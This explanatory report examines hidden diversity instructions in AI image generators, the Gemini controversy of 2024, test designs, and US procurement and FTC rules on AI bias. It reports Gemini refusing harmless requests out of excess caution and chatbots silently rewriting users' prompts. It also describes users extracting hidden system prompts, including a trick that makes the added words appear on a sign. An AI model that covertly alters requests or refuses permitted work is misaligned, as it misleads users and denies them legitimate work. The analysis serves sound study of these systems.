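Although none of the requests mentioned attractiveness, US adults rated the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. On automated measures, faces requested as white scored highest on average and those requested as Nigerian scored lowest. A company could therefore match any baseline exactly and still portray some groups more flatteringly than others.

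### Generators that rewrite the request

Critics who suspect hidden diversity instructions would expect a more varied mix of people from products that rewrite requests. One of the five generators in *BAFIS*, DALL-E 3, is known to rewrite requests, and it produced the most varied mix.

| Generator | White faces, English requests | White faces, German requests |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43.0% | 46.3% |
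| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 69.7% | 81.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8% | 93.8% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91.5% | 88.2% |

DALL-E 3 drew men and women in roughly equal numbers, and its results barely changed between languages. Its rewriting step translates German requests into English, so rewriting probably affects these pictures. But translation alone could explain why the results were similar across languages, without any instruction about diversity.

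OpenAI reports very different figures for the same generator: 90% of the individuals DALL-E 3 depicted were white and 86% were men. Klassert and colleagues tested only requests about occupations and used different racial categories, and the two tests may have used different versions of the rewriting step. Differences in labelling are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 30 percentage points in the share of men. Neither result can be generalised to DALL-E 3 as a whole until someone runs both sets of requests through the same version.

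In a smaller comparison, a commercial product also came closer to an even split between men and women. For five jobs, men made up 68.5% of the people in images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and 84.5% of those in images from the Stable Diffusion models. Gupta and Brown call this a small effect based on Cramér's V, a statistic that shrinks when one group is much smaller than the other, as it was here. A 16-point difference isn't small, but it rests on 100 GPT images, with 20 per job and a single wording.

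Even a large and reliable difference between products would not show that an instruction caused it. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion differ in their training images, image captions, filters and later tuning, and any of these could change who appears. In *BAFIS*, FLUX.1-dev generated more women than men, even though it is an open model with no built-in rewriting step. To isolate the effect of rewriting, a tester would have to send the original and rewritten requests to the same generator.

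Balestri suggests that Gemini's skew toward women may come from an overcorrection for diversity. The racial results make that less convincing, because the software classified none of Gemini's 1,600 generated people as Black or Asian, which would be a strange result if Gemini had been instructed to diversify. However, the test used the API, so it can't rule out such an instruction in the Gemini app.

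## Diversity instructions in image generators and what they change

If an image tool uses a language model to rewrite requests, the company can influence who appears in a picture by changing that model's instructions, without retraining anything.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "a photo of a firefighter". The language model receives those words along with the company's instructions, which might tell it to add visual detail and to state each person's gender and ethnic background if the user hasn't. It then writes a longer request, such as "photo of a South Asian woman in firefighting gear beside a red engine at dusk". The image model receives only this longer request, which doesn't mark the user's own words, so it treats "woman" the same way as "firefighter".

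When a user asks for a picture of one person, rewriting the prompt can add diversity only by varying the person from one request to the next. One user might get a white man, and another who types the same words might not. In a picture of a group, rewriting can vary the people within the picture, which users are much more likely to notice.

All this depends on the language model judging correctly whether the user left the person's race open. "A white veterinarian with a dog" is an easy case. "A 1943 German soldier" is harder because it doesn't mention race, but history makes most possible additions wrong. A system that checks only whether the user named a race will treat race as open for the soldier, just as it does for the firefighter.

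OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) includes a failure in which the rewritten prompt for a scene about tiny potato kings put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

Rules for rewriting prompts can also interfere with each other. OpenAI had ChatGPT remove famous names from prompts to avoid pictures of real people. In one example from OpenAI's system card, LeBron James riding in the Kentucky Derby becomes "a professional basketball player", which no longer indicates his race. A diversity rule could then add one, although OpenAI doesn't report that this happened.

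### OpenAI's measures from 2022 to 2024

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for requests that describe a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting share. If it compares two shares, the first was at most about 8%, but the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

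OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". Users suspected that it added words to their requests, partly because stray words appeared in some pictures. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes the researcher Jamie Simon, who found the stray words surprising because generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt does. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) later described the technique as adding hidden terms such as "Black", "female" or "Asian".

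OpenAI was more open about DALL-E 3. It wrote in the system card that the people in early testers' images were mostly white, young and female, so it had used the system prompt to tune ChatGPT's rewriting of users' prompts "to specify more diverse descriptions of people". The card shows portraits of a veterinarian from before and after the change. OpenAI also acknowledged that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt" and may not suit every user.

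OpenAI also scored several versions of the rewriting step against the behaviour it wanted. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step, by a model trained for the purpose, raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without that step, partly for speed. The released version therefore achieved about a fifth of the improvement OpenAI knew it could make. The scores rate the rewritten text, not the pictures, and are meaningful only relative to each other.

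The card doesn't give the wording of the instructions. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) reproduced text that another user had extracted from ChatGPT and that he had then recovered himself. It told ChatGPT to "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people" by stating everyone's ethnic descent and gender, and not to give everyone in a given occupation the same gender or race. The card's account of what OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to do makes this text more credible than most recovered prompts.

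The recovered rule required ChatGPT to adjust only descriptions of humans, leave the origins of fictional characters unchanged and "maintain the original prompt's intent". None of the exceptions that Willison quotes explicitly covers historical groups, so whether ChatGPT adjusted a request for medieval kings depended on how it interpreted "intent".

Users could click on a picture to read the rewritten prompt that had produced it, as Willison did with his pictures of a pelican in a monocle. But the instructions told ChatGPT not to list these prompts in its replies, so people who didn't know to click would have missed them.

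By December 2023 the rule had become more specific. In an essay for a University of Oxford site, Conitzer and Leben quote a version that Leben recovered that month. ChatGPT was to use "all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability", and the examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. The list leaves out East Asians and includes white people twice, so if ChatGPT had simply picked from it at random, a third of the people would have been white.

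A month later, Conitzer found that the rule had disappeared from the recovered prompt. The two do not know why OpenAI dropped it. The removal came before the Gemini controversy broke out in February, so it can't have been a reaction to that.

Some requests were still being rewritten for diversity in March and April 2024, when Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 and read the rewritten text (*Rendering misrepresentation*, 2024). "A group of rich people" became "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some variety of skin tones. When they asked for "rich people" instead, the rewritten text did not mention diversity, and the pictures showed little diversity.

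Baum and Villasenor also asked 20 times for "a successful person" and got 20 young men who appeared to be white. The rewritten prompts described the person in a tailored suit in a city office but did not mention ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model must have added those. Reading these prompts let them attribute some stereotypes to the language model and others to the image model, which they could not have done from the pictures alone.

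In OpenAI's 2025 test, DALL-E 3's pictures of individuals mostly showed white people, and 81% of the people in its pictures of groups were white. OpenAI says a chat model passed the requests to DALL-E 3, so a rule giving every descent an equal chance was either no longer in force or not working.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google added the ability to generate pictures of people to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and turned it off about three weeks later. The evidence about those weeks consists of users' screenshots, Google's statements and recovered text.

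The screenshots are good evidence of what Gemini produced. According to 9to5Google, the post that drew attention to the problem showed requests for Australian, American, British and German women, all of which produced women with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, who managed the product, pointed out that such pictures were not incorrect. The historical pictures were harder to defend, such as the multiracial Nazis and medieval British kings of unlikely origins that Ars Technica describes. Other users complained that Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people, as Fox Business reported in *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*.

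In a screenshot reproduced by Know Your Meme, a user asked Gemini for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini instead offered a written description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user hadn't mentioned any. Extra words had probably reached Gemini as if the user had written them, but Gemini could also have made up the phrase.

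Google's fullest explanation was *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group or to produce inaccurate historical images.

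Google admitted that it had deliberately aimed for variety and that this had produced false pictures. But Raghavan didn't mention added words or a system prompt, and "tuning" could mean further training, written instructions or both. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai conceded that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", but he didn't identify the cause. He promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing.

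The claim that Gemini inserted ethnic terms is based on material Google never confirmed. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that the AI expert Peter Gostev had shared a way to reveal the rewritten requests two weeks earlier, and had observed that Google's rewriting explicitly added different ethnicities. An X user also got Gemini to describe such a system. One reported trick was to end a request with "with a sign that says", which made the added words appear on the sign.

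Rewriting is still the most likely explanation. It explains the Fairchild reply and the signs as well as the pictures, and OpenAI had already used the same method. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* also attributed the failures to rewritten requests. Further training could have produced the pictures, but it would not easily explain why a model responded as if the user had typed words about diversity.

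### Comparing the accusation with the record

Critics of "mandated diversity" usually claim that a company instructed its tool to diversify the people in its images, whatever the user wanted. Some also claim that the aim was to exclude white people. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

| Part of the accusation | ChatGPT with DALL-E 3, late 2023 | Gemini, February 2024 |
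|---|---|---|
| The company wanted more varied people | OpenAI confirmed it | Google confirmed it |
| A written instruction asked for them | OpenAI confirmed it, and users recovered the wording | Likely, but Google never confirmed it |
| The measure changed the pictures | OpenAI published examples | Google admitted it |
| It changed pictures where it shouldn't have | OpenAI admitted some cases | Google admitted it |
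| The company meant to exclude white people | No sign of it in the recovered text | Google denied it |

The table leaves out frequency, because neither company published a count of how often its measure went wrong, and screenshots can't supply one.

Google intended to show variety in pictures of ordinary people, and Krawczyk defended that policy during the controversy, saying "We will continue to do this for open ended prompts". The historical errors look much more like a rule applied too widely than something Google intended. A company trying to rewrite European history would presumably not have started by showing Nazis as multiracial. Ars Technica, citing The Verge's coverage, notes that those pictures offended people who thought they erased past discrimination.

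The refusals are the best evidence for a bias against white people. Raghavan's explanation, general over-caution, would be convincing if Gemini had refused requests for Black couples and for white couples equally often, but caution alone can't explain the difference if it mostly refused the white ones. Platformer read the refusals as a bug rather than a policy choice, which seems plausible, but a paired test at the time would have been much better evidence than either side's interpretation.

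### Adding a diversity instruction on purpose

The Gemini affair prompted an experiment on historical accuracy. For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of 756 groups of people from historical events, 600 for testing race and 156 for gender. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of each group, with and without a phrase asking for diversity. They could not include Gemini because Google had disabled its ability to generate pictures of people.

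Software sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial categories. The main score is the share of categories that match the real group, meaning they appear in both the picture and the group or in neither. If everyone in the real group was white and the picture shows white and Black people, six of the seven categories match, for a score of 86%. If the picture shows white people and people from four other categories, the score falls to 43%.

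The table gives DALL-E 3's results for race. The last column, converted from percentages in the study, shows how many more racial categories a picture contained, on average, than the historical group did.

| Added to the request | Categories right | Largest group right | Extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 77.4% | 1.3 |
| People "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 72.3% | 2.0 |
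| A statement that anyone can have the role, whatever their race | 56.4% | 72.2% | 2.2 |
| Diverse groups, plus historical facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 78.2% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can have the role, plus historical facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 81.1% | 1.0 |

Either phrase lowered accuracy by about 8 points, so the average picture had roughly 0.6 more errors across the seven categories. With 600 cases, a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points, perhaps because it follows instructions less closely.

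Wan and colleagues emphasise a larger number, an average rise of 182% in how far diversity exceeded the historical record. That average depends mostly on the gender results, where the starting figure was small. One of DALL-E 3's gender rows is also identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error. For race alone, the excess rose by 50% with one phrase and 63% with the other.

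DALL-E 3's pictures were often wrong even without an added diversity instruction. The software that labels the faces may have caused some of these errors. DALL-E 3's own rewriting of requests may have caused others, because it could have added diversity to requests the experiment meant to leave unchanged. If it did, the experiment measured only the effect of a second diversity instruction and may understate the full effect.

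Whether the added pictures were errors is also debatable. A user who asks for the founding fathers "from diverse racial groups" has asked for an inaccurate picture, and a good tool would draw it. OpenAI takes that view in its test of historical accuracy, where a user's explicit request takes priority over historical accuracy. The pictures in the experiment count as errors only if a company adds the phrase without the user's knowledge.

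The retrieved facts more than made up for the loss. In those runs, a language model first looked up on Wikipedia who had taken part in the event, then added that to the request. So a company can ask for diversity and still depict history accurately, at least for well-documented events. However, the researchers also compiled the correct answers from Wikipedia, which gave this method an advantage it would lack with more obscure groups.

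*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) tested how precisely a phrase can control the mix of skin tones in generated images. The researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion to make headshots for 30 occupations and measured skin tone. Without any intervention, dark skin appeared in under 2% of the pictures for high-status jobs and over 48% of those for low-status ones. They then applied EntiGen, an earlier method that adds fixed wording to the request. The goal was an even split between light, medium and dark skin, but people with dark skin made up 78% of the pictures for high-status jobs and 93% for low-status ones.

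They attribute the overshoot to captions in the training data, which mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the word "dark" strongly affects the picture while "light" has little effect. They did not test this explanation by changing the captions, but the overshoot itself is clear. A company could therefore instruct a generator to draw equal shares and find that it rarely draws white people. If something similar happened in Gemini, the pictures would be weak evidence of what mix Google had wanted.

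Nizam and Davis propose letting users choose the mix themselves. A user might pick equal shares, the makeup of a national workforce or some other target. The system looks up figures where it needs them, records its sources and divides the pictures accordingly. For 90 pictures with equal shares, 30 requests would specify light skin, 30 medium and 30 dark. The distance from the target is

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

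where $K$ is the number of skin-tone groups, $p_i$ is the share of the pictures showing group $i$, and $q_i$ is the share the user asked for. The average distance was 0.129 with no intervention, 0.378 with EntiGen and 0.030 with the new method. EntiGen thus left the pictures much further from an even split than doing nothing.

When the user declares a target, errors are easy to detect because anyone can compare the pictures with it. A target is more suitable for a set of stock photographs than for a single picture of a doctor. The researchers acknowledge that users could also choose a target that excludes a group.

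### The dispute over rewriting

Defenders of these instructions can point out that images can be skewed even when the request is left unchanged. A user who asked for a successful person 20 times in 2024 got essentially the same young white man each time. Raghavan argued that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. Rewriting requests can fix this without retraining the model, and a company can withdraw a bad instruction within hours.

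A correction can be based on a wrong assumption about the default, though. OpenAI's early testers got mostly women from DALL-E 3, while the requests in its 2025 test produced mostly men, so an instruction designed for one set of requests could make the balance worse in the other. The company must also choose a target, and giving every group an equal chance of appearing can produce results that differ greatly from reality. Conitzer and Leben calculate that if five groups were equally likely to appear, 20% of the doctors in the pictures would be Black, compared with 6% of actual US doctors.

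Many critics object mainly to the company changing users' prompts without telling them. A user who can't see the added words can't remove them, and may conclude that the tool is broken or that Google has contempt for them. This objection doesn't depend on politics, since it would apply equally to an instruction that made everyone in the pictures white.

Conitzer and Leben consider a left-wing version of the complaint, that companies should leave a biased model's pictures alone so that everyone can see the problem. They reply that written instructions at least let the public discuss a company's choices and find mistakes in them, whereas other methods of steering a model are harder to inspect. This is a good argument for instructions that people can read, but Google did not publish Gemini's.

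Showing users the rewritten request, with a button to undo the changes, would address much of the objection to secrecy. But every image generator draws some kinds of people by default, and this change would not settle which ones it should draw.

### What is known about image tools in 2026

The companies have since changed their image tools so much that the old instructions are a poor guide to the new products. Google's *ย้ายข้อมูลจาก Imagen ไปยังโมเดล Gemini Nano Banana*, a Thai-language guide for developers, gave August 17, 2026 as the shutdown date for all Imagen models, including the one that generated Gemini's pictures in 2024. Gemini's own image models replace them, so nobody can rerun the original combination of Gemini and Imagen.

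When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in 2025, it planned to improve the mix of people in generated images through post-training, including on more diverse examples, rather than through instructions. If it did so, the policy would not appear in the system prompt.

The newer tools still add detail to users' requests. In the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, the model can reason and search the web to turn "a basic prompt" into a finished image. OpenAI also trained this mode to change requests that break the company's rules into safe ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI declined to explain the model's design. OpenAI's September report on ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes checks that block forbidden content but includes no instructions about who should appear in a picture.

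Evidence from users is limited and mixed. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* reports that in April 2026, ChatGPT drew the doctor and the chief executive as white men and the nurse as a white woman when the requests contained no demographic words. Three pictures can't establish a default, but these results would be unexpected if ChatGPT were diversifying every occupation.

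A month earlier, Jonas36332540k23q (2026), in *I can't get white people*, had complained on Adobe's user forum that its generator kept drawing Indian people even when asked for a young white couple, and called this intentional. Another user replied that the word "Caucasian" worked better. That would be at least as consistent with a model that responds weakly to the word "white" as with a secret instruction.

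### A test for a current product

To settle a claim like that, testers need three kinds of request, because a tool can behave well on one and badly on another.

| Kind of request | Example | Score | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "a firefighter" | Demographic skew | The instruction changes the mix of people | The mix is the same with and without it |
| Fully specified | "a white veterinarian with a dog" | Share of pictures that match the request | The instruction lowers the share | The share stays equally high |
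| Historical | "a 1943 German soldier" | Share of pictures that match the record | The instruction lowers accuracy | Accuracy stays the same |

A test should send each request to the same image model in three forms: as the user wrote it, as the chatbot rewrites it without the diversity instruction, and as the chatbot rewrites it with all its instructions. The difference between the images from the last two is the effect of the diversity instruction. Comparing only the first and third would mix that effect with the rewrite's other changes, such as setting every image of a successful person in an office tower.

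The specified requests should come in matched versions for different groups, since image models sometimes ignore details without any instruction to do so. To test for a bias against white people, let $m$ be the share of pictures that match the request, for white ($w$) and Black ($b$) people, with and without the instruction. The quantity of interest is

$$D = (m_{w,\text{with}} - m_{w,\text{without}}) - (m_{b,\text{with}} - m_{b,\text{without}})$$

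Suppose the instruction lowers the share from 95% to 70% for white people and raises it from 90% to 92% for Black people. Then $D$ is −27 percentage points, which would be strong evidence of unequal treatment. With 400 pictures in each of the four conditions, the standard error would be about 3 points if the pictures were independent, and larger if the effect varied between requests. If both shares fell by 25 points, $D$ would be zero, and the tool would be failing to follow users' requests without singling out white people.

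For the historical requests, OpenAI has a test that others could build on. It checks whether the people in a picture have the characteristics the request implies, as with "The founding fathers". DALL-E 3 passed 92% of the time and GPT-4o's generator 97%. But the test includes only cases with no variation among the people, so it can't detect a tool that draws everyone in a racially mixed army as white. A fair version would also need mixed groups. Testers should decide on the correct answers before generating any pictures, and the people who label the faces shouldn't know which instructions were used.

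If the instruction changed only the results of neutral requests, the company would have altered a default without overriding what users asked for. Critics could still object to the chosen mix or to the secrecy. A fall in the other two scores would support the stronger accusation that the tool forces diversity on people who have asked for something else. If the scores were equally bad with and without the instruction, the cause would lie in training or in another part of the product.

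Outsiders could run much of this on DALL-E 3 because they could read its rewritten requests. Where one model both interprets the request and draws the picture, there may be no separate text to intercept, and only the company can delete the instruction. Outsiders can still measure whether the finished product produces what users request. For the Adobe complaint, they could request a hundred pictures each of "a young white couple", "a young Caucasian couple" and "a young Black couple". If "Caucasian" nearly always produced a white couple and "white" seldom did, the cause would more likely be how the model handles the word "white" than an instruction to leave white people out.

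## What US federal rules ask vendors to show

Outsiders can't make a company reveal its chatbot's instructions, but a large customer can refuse to buy until it does. On July 23, 2025, President Trump gave US agencies that role by signing Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order covers only the versions of language models that agencies buy.

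### Two principles and an exception

Under the order, agencies may buy only models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires that a model not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

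The ban on encoding judgments therefore depends on intent and disclosure as well as slant. A developer who writes a mild lean into a secret prompt breaks the ban, but one whose model picked up a strong left-wing lean from its training data without anyone intending it does not. An agency cannot use a political quiz to tell these cases apart.

It is less clear whether unintentional bias would break the rule against manipulating responses. "Manipulate" suggests a purpose, but the order doesn't define the word. The truth-seeking principle doesn't mention intent, so a model could violate it through unintentional error.

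The order's main example is an image model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributes this to training, but the more likely cause is that users' requests were rewritten before the model generated the images. Its other examples are a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements and one that objected to misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples are complaints that conservatives make about AI.

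### The documents a vendor supplies

In December 2025, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, and the memorandum is usually known by its number, M-26-04. Whenever an agency seeks offers for a language model, it must request four things:

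- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

None of these has to include the system prompt, so a vendor could supply all four without revealing a political instruction.

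An agency can ask for more if its planned use of the model calls for it. It can request the system prompt, particularly the parts about questions on which reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask what kinds of output the filters block and request the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics. Vendors may have to disclose changes they made to comply with another government's regulations. A company that resells someone else's model may have to disclose any prompts, filters or further training it added.

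Where practicable, agencies should not demand model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or other sensitive technical data. This protects trade secrets, but it usually prevents an agency from running the model on its own computers with one instruction removed. The memorandum suggests asking about tools that let an agency write its own system instructions, but these are added to the vendor's. An agency could therefore add an instruction and compare the answers, but it would need the vendor's help to remove any of the vendor's instructions.

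Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, which must include a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. These reports can alert an agency to a problem but, like screenshots, can't show how often it occurs. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor for removing the model. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

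The rules for image tools are looser. Agencies only have to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request, even though the order's main example was a set of pictures. Neither the order nor the guidance covers a chatbot that rewrites a request and passes it to an image generator. In such a product, a language model receives the diversity instruction, so an agency could reasonably apply the full rules to it.

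### An open instruction and a hidden one

Suppose a vendor offers an agency a chatbot that writes and illustrates leaflets. Its system prompt includes this line: "If the user hasn't specified the race or sex of a person in a picture, vary both." The agency decides to apply the principles to the whole product.

The vendor has a good defence if it prints that line in the user guide and shows the rewritten request beside each picture. Any ideological judgment in the line is then readily accessible to the user, and the order directs OMB to accept disclosure of the system prompt as a way to comply. But the order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which fits this line fairly well. The exception for visible judgments applies only to the ban on encoding them, so a strict official might still reject the product under the rule against manipulating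 responses. The lenient reading seems better, because the order describes the neutrality principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments".

Disclosing the chatbot's instructions would not excuse historical errors. If a user asks for a picture of the delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and half of them are women, the picture is inaccurate even if the user has read those instructions. The vendor could still argue that the truth-seeking principle covers only requests for "factual information or analysis", and that an illustration is neither.

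Suppose instead that the vendor keeps the line out of every document and tells the chatbot not to reveal it. The instruction is deliberate, and users didn't ask for it and can't see it, so the vendor has broken the ban if the instruction expresses an ideological judgment. The order doesn't define that term, and the vendor might reply that customers prefer varied pictures. An agency that had requested only the four minimum documents would probably never learn of the instruction. Varied pictures might make its staff suspicious, but training could also produce them.

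Many vendors would presumably prefer to show the prompt to the contracting office in confidence but not to the employees who use the chatbot. The order's exception depends on what the end user can see, while under the memorandum, vendors send most of their evidence to the agency. Neither text makes clear whether this confidential disclosure is enough.

The order and the memorandum also don't require anyone to show that the instruction works, although an ablation would settle whether it does. If the image generator drew the same mix of people without the instruction, the vendor could argue that it had encoded nothing into the outputs.

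### Contract clauses since March 2026

Agencies have turned the principles into contract terms that differ on intent and disclosure.

| Text | What breaches neutrality | Does showing users the judgment excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and M-26-04 | Manipulating responses in favour of a dogma, or intentionally encoding ideological judgments | Yes, for encoded judgments |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same | No such exception |
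| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers that favour or disfavour a side, whether or not anyone intended it | No such exception |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | No express ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Not addressed |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, circulated the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft left out the exception for judgments that users can see, so the imagined vendor would have lost its best defence. The government could also have run its own tests on the product "as deployed and configured for government users", which would have avoided the problem of differences between the API and the product. However, it would not have had to show vendors the questions or the scoring.

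The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has the strictest clause of the four. It bars a model's answers from promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. A bias that came entirely from training data would breach this clause. Contractors must test for bias (with paired prompts where feasible), recheck the product every year and describe their system prompts on request. If they don't fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or pursue termination.

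Taken literally, the clause also conflicts with its own demand for accuracy. A correct answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages a viewpoint.

GSA revised its draft twice. The June version gave contractors written notice and a chance to correct problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It still drew more than 75 comments. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a contractors' coalition saying that companies that only operate or supply someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The complaint is fair because a reseller may know no more than the agency does about how the developer trained the model.

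The General Services Administration (GSA) dropped the ban on partisan judgments from the final version of its AI clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias, and GSA capped their liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. But the government can suspend a model at any time and kept the right to run automated tests.

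The Pentagon followed on October 20 with a memo that makes compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the contract language to its own purchases (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The same model could therefore meet one agency's definition of neutrality but not another's.

### Who decides what is neutral

Much of the evidence comes from vendors, who under M-26-04 choose the political questions, run the tests and report the results. The Energy Department's clause is unclear about who chooses the test questions, describing them as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined". Independent testing would help, but if an agency writes its own secret test, the vendor can't check whether the wording of the questions produced the result.

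M-26-04 also sets no passing score. A model can do well on one paired test and badly on a stricter one, as GPT-5.5 did, and a vendor could truthfully submit only the better result. But the memorandum asks for the method as well as the result, so a well-informed official could spot a lenient test. There is also a case for leaving out a threshold, because the order told OMB to avoid over-prescription and a fixed score on a known test would encourage vendors to train for that test.

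The most serious objection is that the administration in power will decide what counts as ideological. In August, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups told GSA that its undefined terms could let an administration press developers to change their models for political reasons (EPIC, 2026). The order gives some grounds for this fear. It names only DEI as a dogma, and it defines DEI to include the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarised research on unconscious bias might satisfy the truth-seeking principle and still be accused of breaching neutrality.

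Vought's memorandum leaves out the words "such as DEI" when it states the principle, which makes the wording more even-handed. A later administration could use that wording against a model that favoured conservatives.

Defenders can reply that asking for documents is much less intrusive than prescribing answers. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that M-26-04 doesn't prohibit agencies from buying any particular model. A company can keep a controversial instruction that it discloses, and can sell a different version to the public. This defends the memorandum well, but the Energy Department's clause less well, because under that clause officials judge the answers and disclosure doesn't excuse the vendor.

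GSA's final clause removed some of the risk. Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the near-disappearance of the principles with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected that "ideological content" means different things to different people. She worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor. This is hard to predict from the clause alone because so much depends on which tests officials choose.

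### Consumer law and investigations

The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 would apply a similar test of intent and disclosure to products for the public. According to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026), technical errors and hallucinations would not automatically break the law, but deliberately changing factual outputs without adequate disclosure could.

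The proposal covers training as well as instructions. Rozen and Godoy report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026) that companies could be at risk for training chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. Complying with a state law would not be a defence. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives Colorado's AI law as an example of a law that might tempt companies to steer their systems' outputs.

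A company could avoid deceiving customers by telling them truthfully that its model puts other aims ahead of what they asked for or would expect. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reads the proposal as requiring companies to say so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, which is a higher standard than "readily accessible". A line in the imagined vendor's user guide might satisfy the executive order but not the FTC. A notice beside every picture would probably satisfy both.

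EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by letting the agency judge which outputs are accurate enough. EFF also argued that the vague wording would make it easier for officials to improperly pressure developers. The law firm BCLP (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to show in each case that a company had deceived its customers, but a vague threat can influence a cautious company long before that.

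In September, it became public that the FTC is conducting a broad inquiry into the safety of AI systems, which includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In June, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over harm to users, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. Neither of these prominent investigations is evidence that regulators suspect the companies of political bias.
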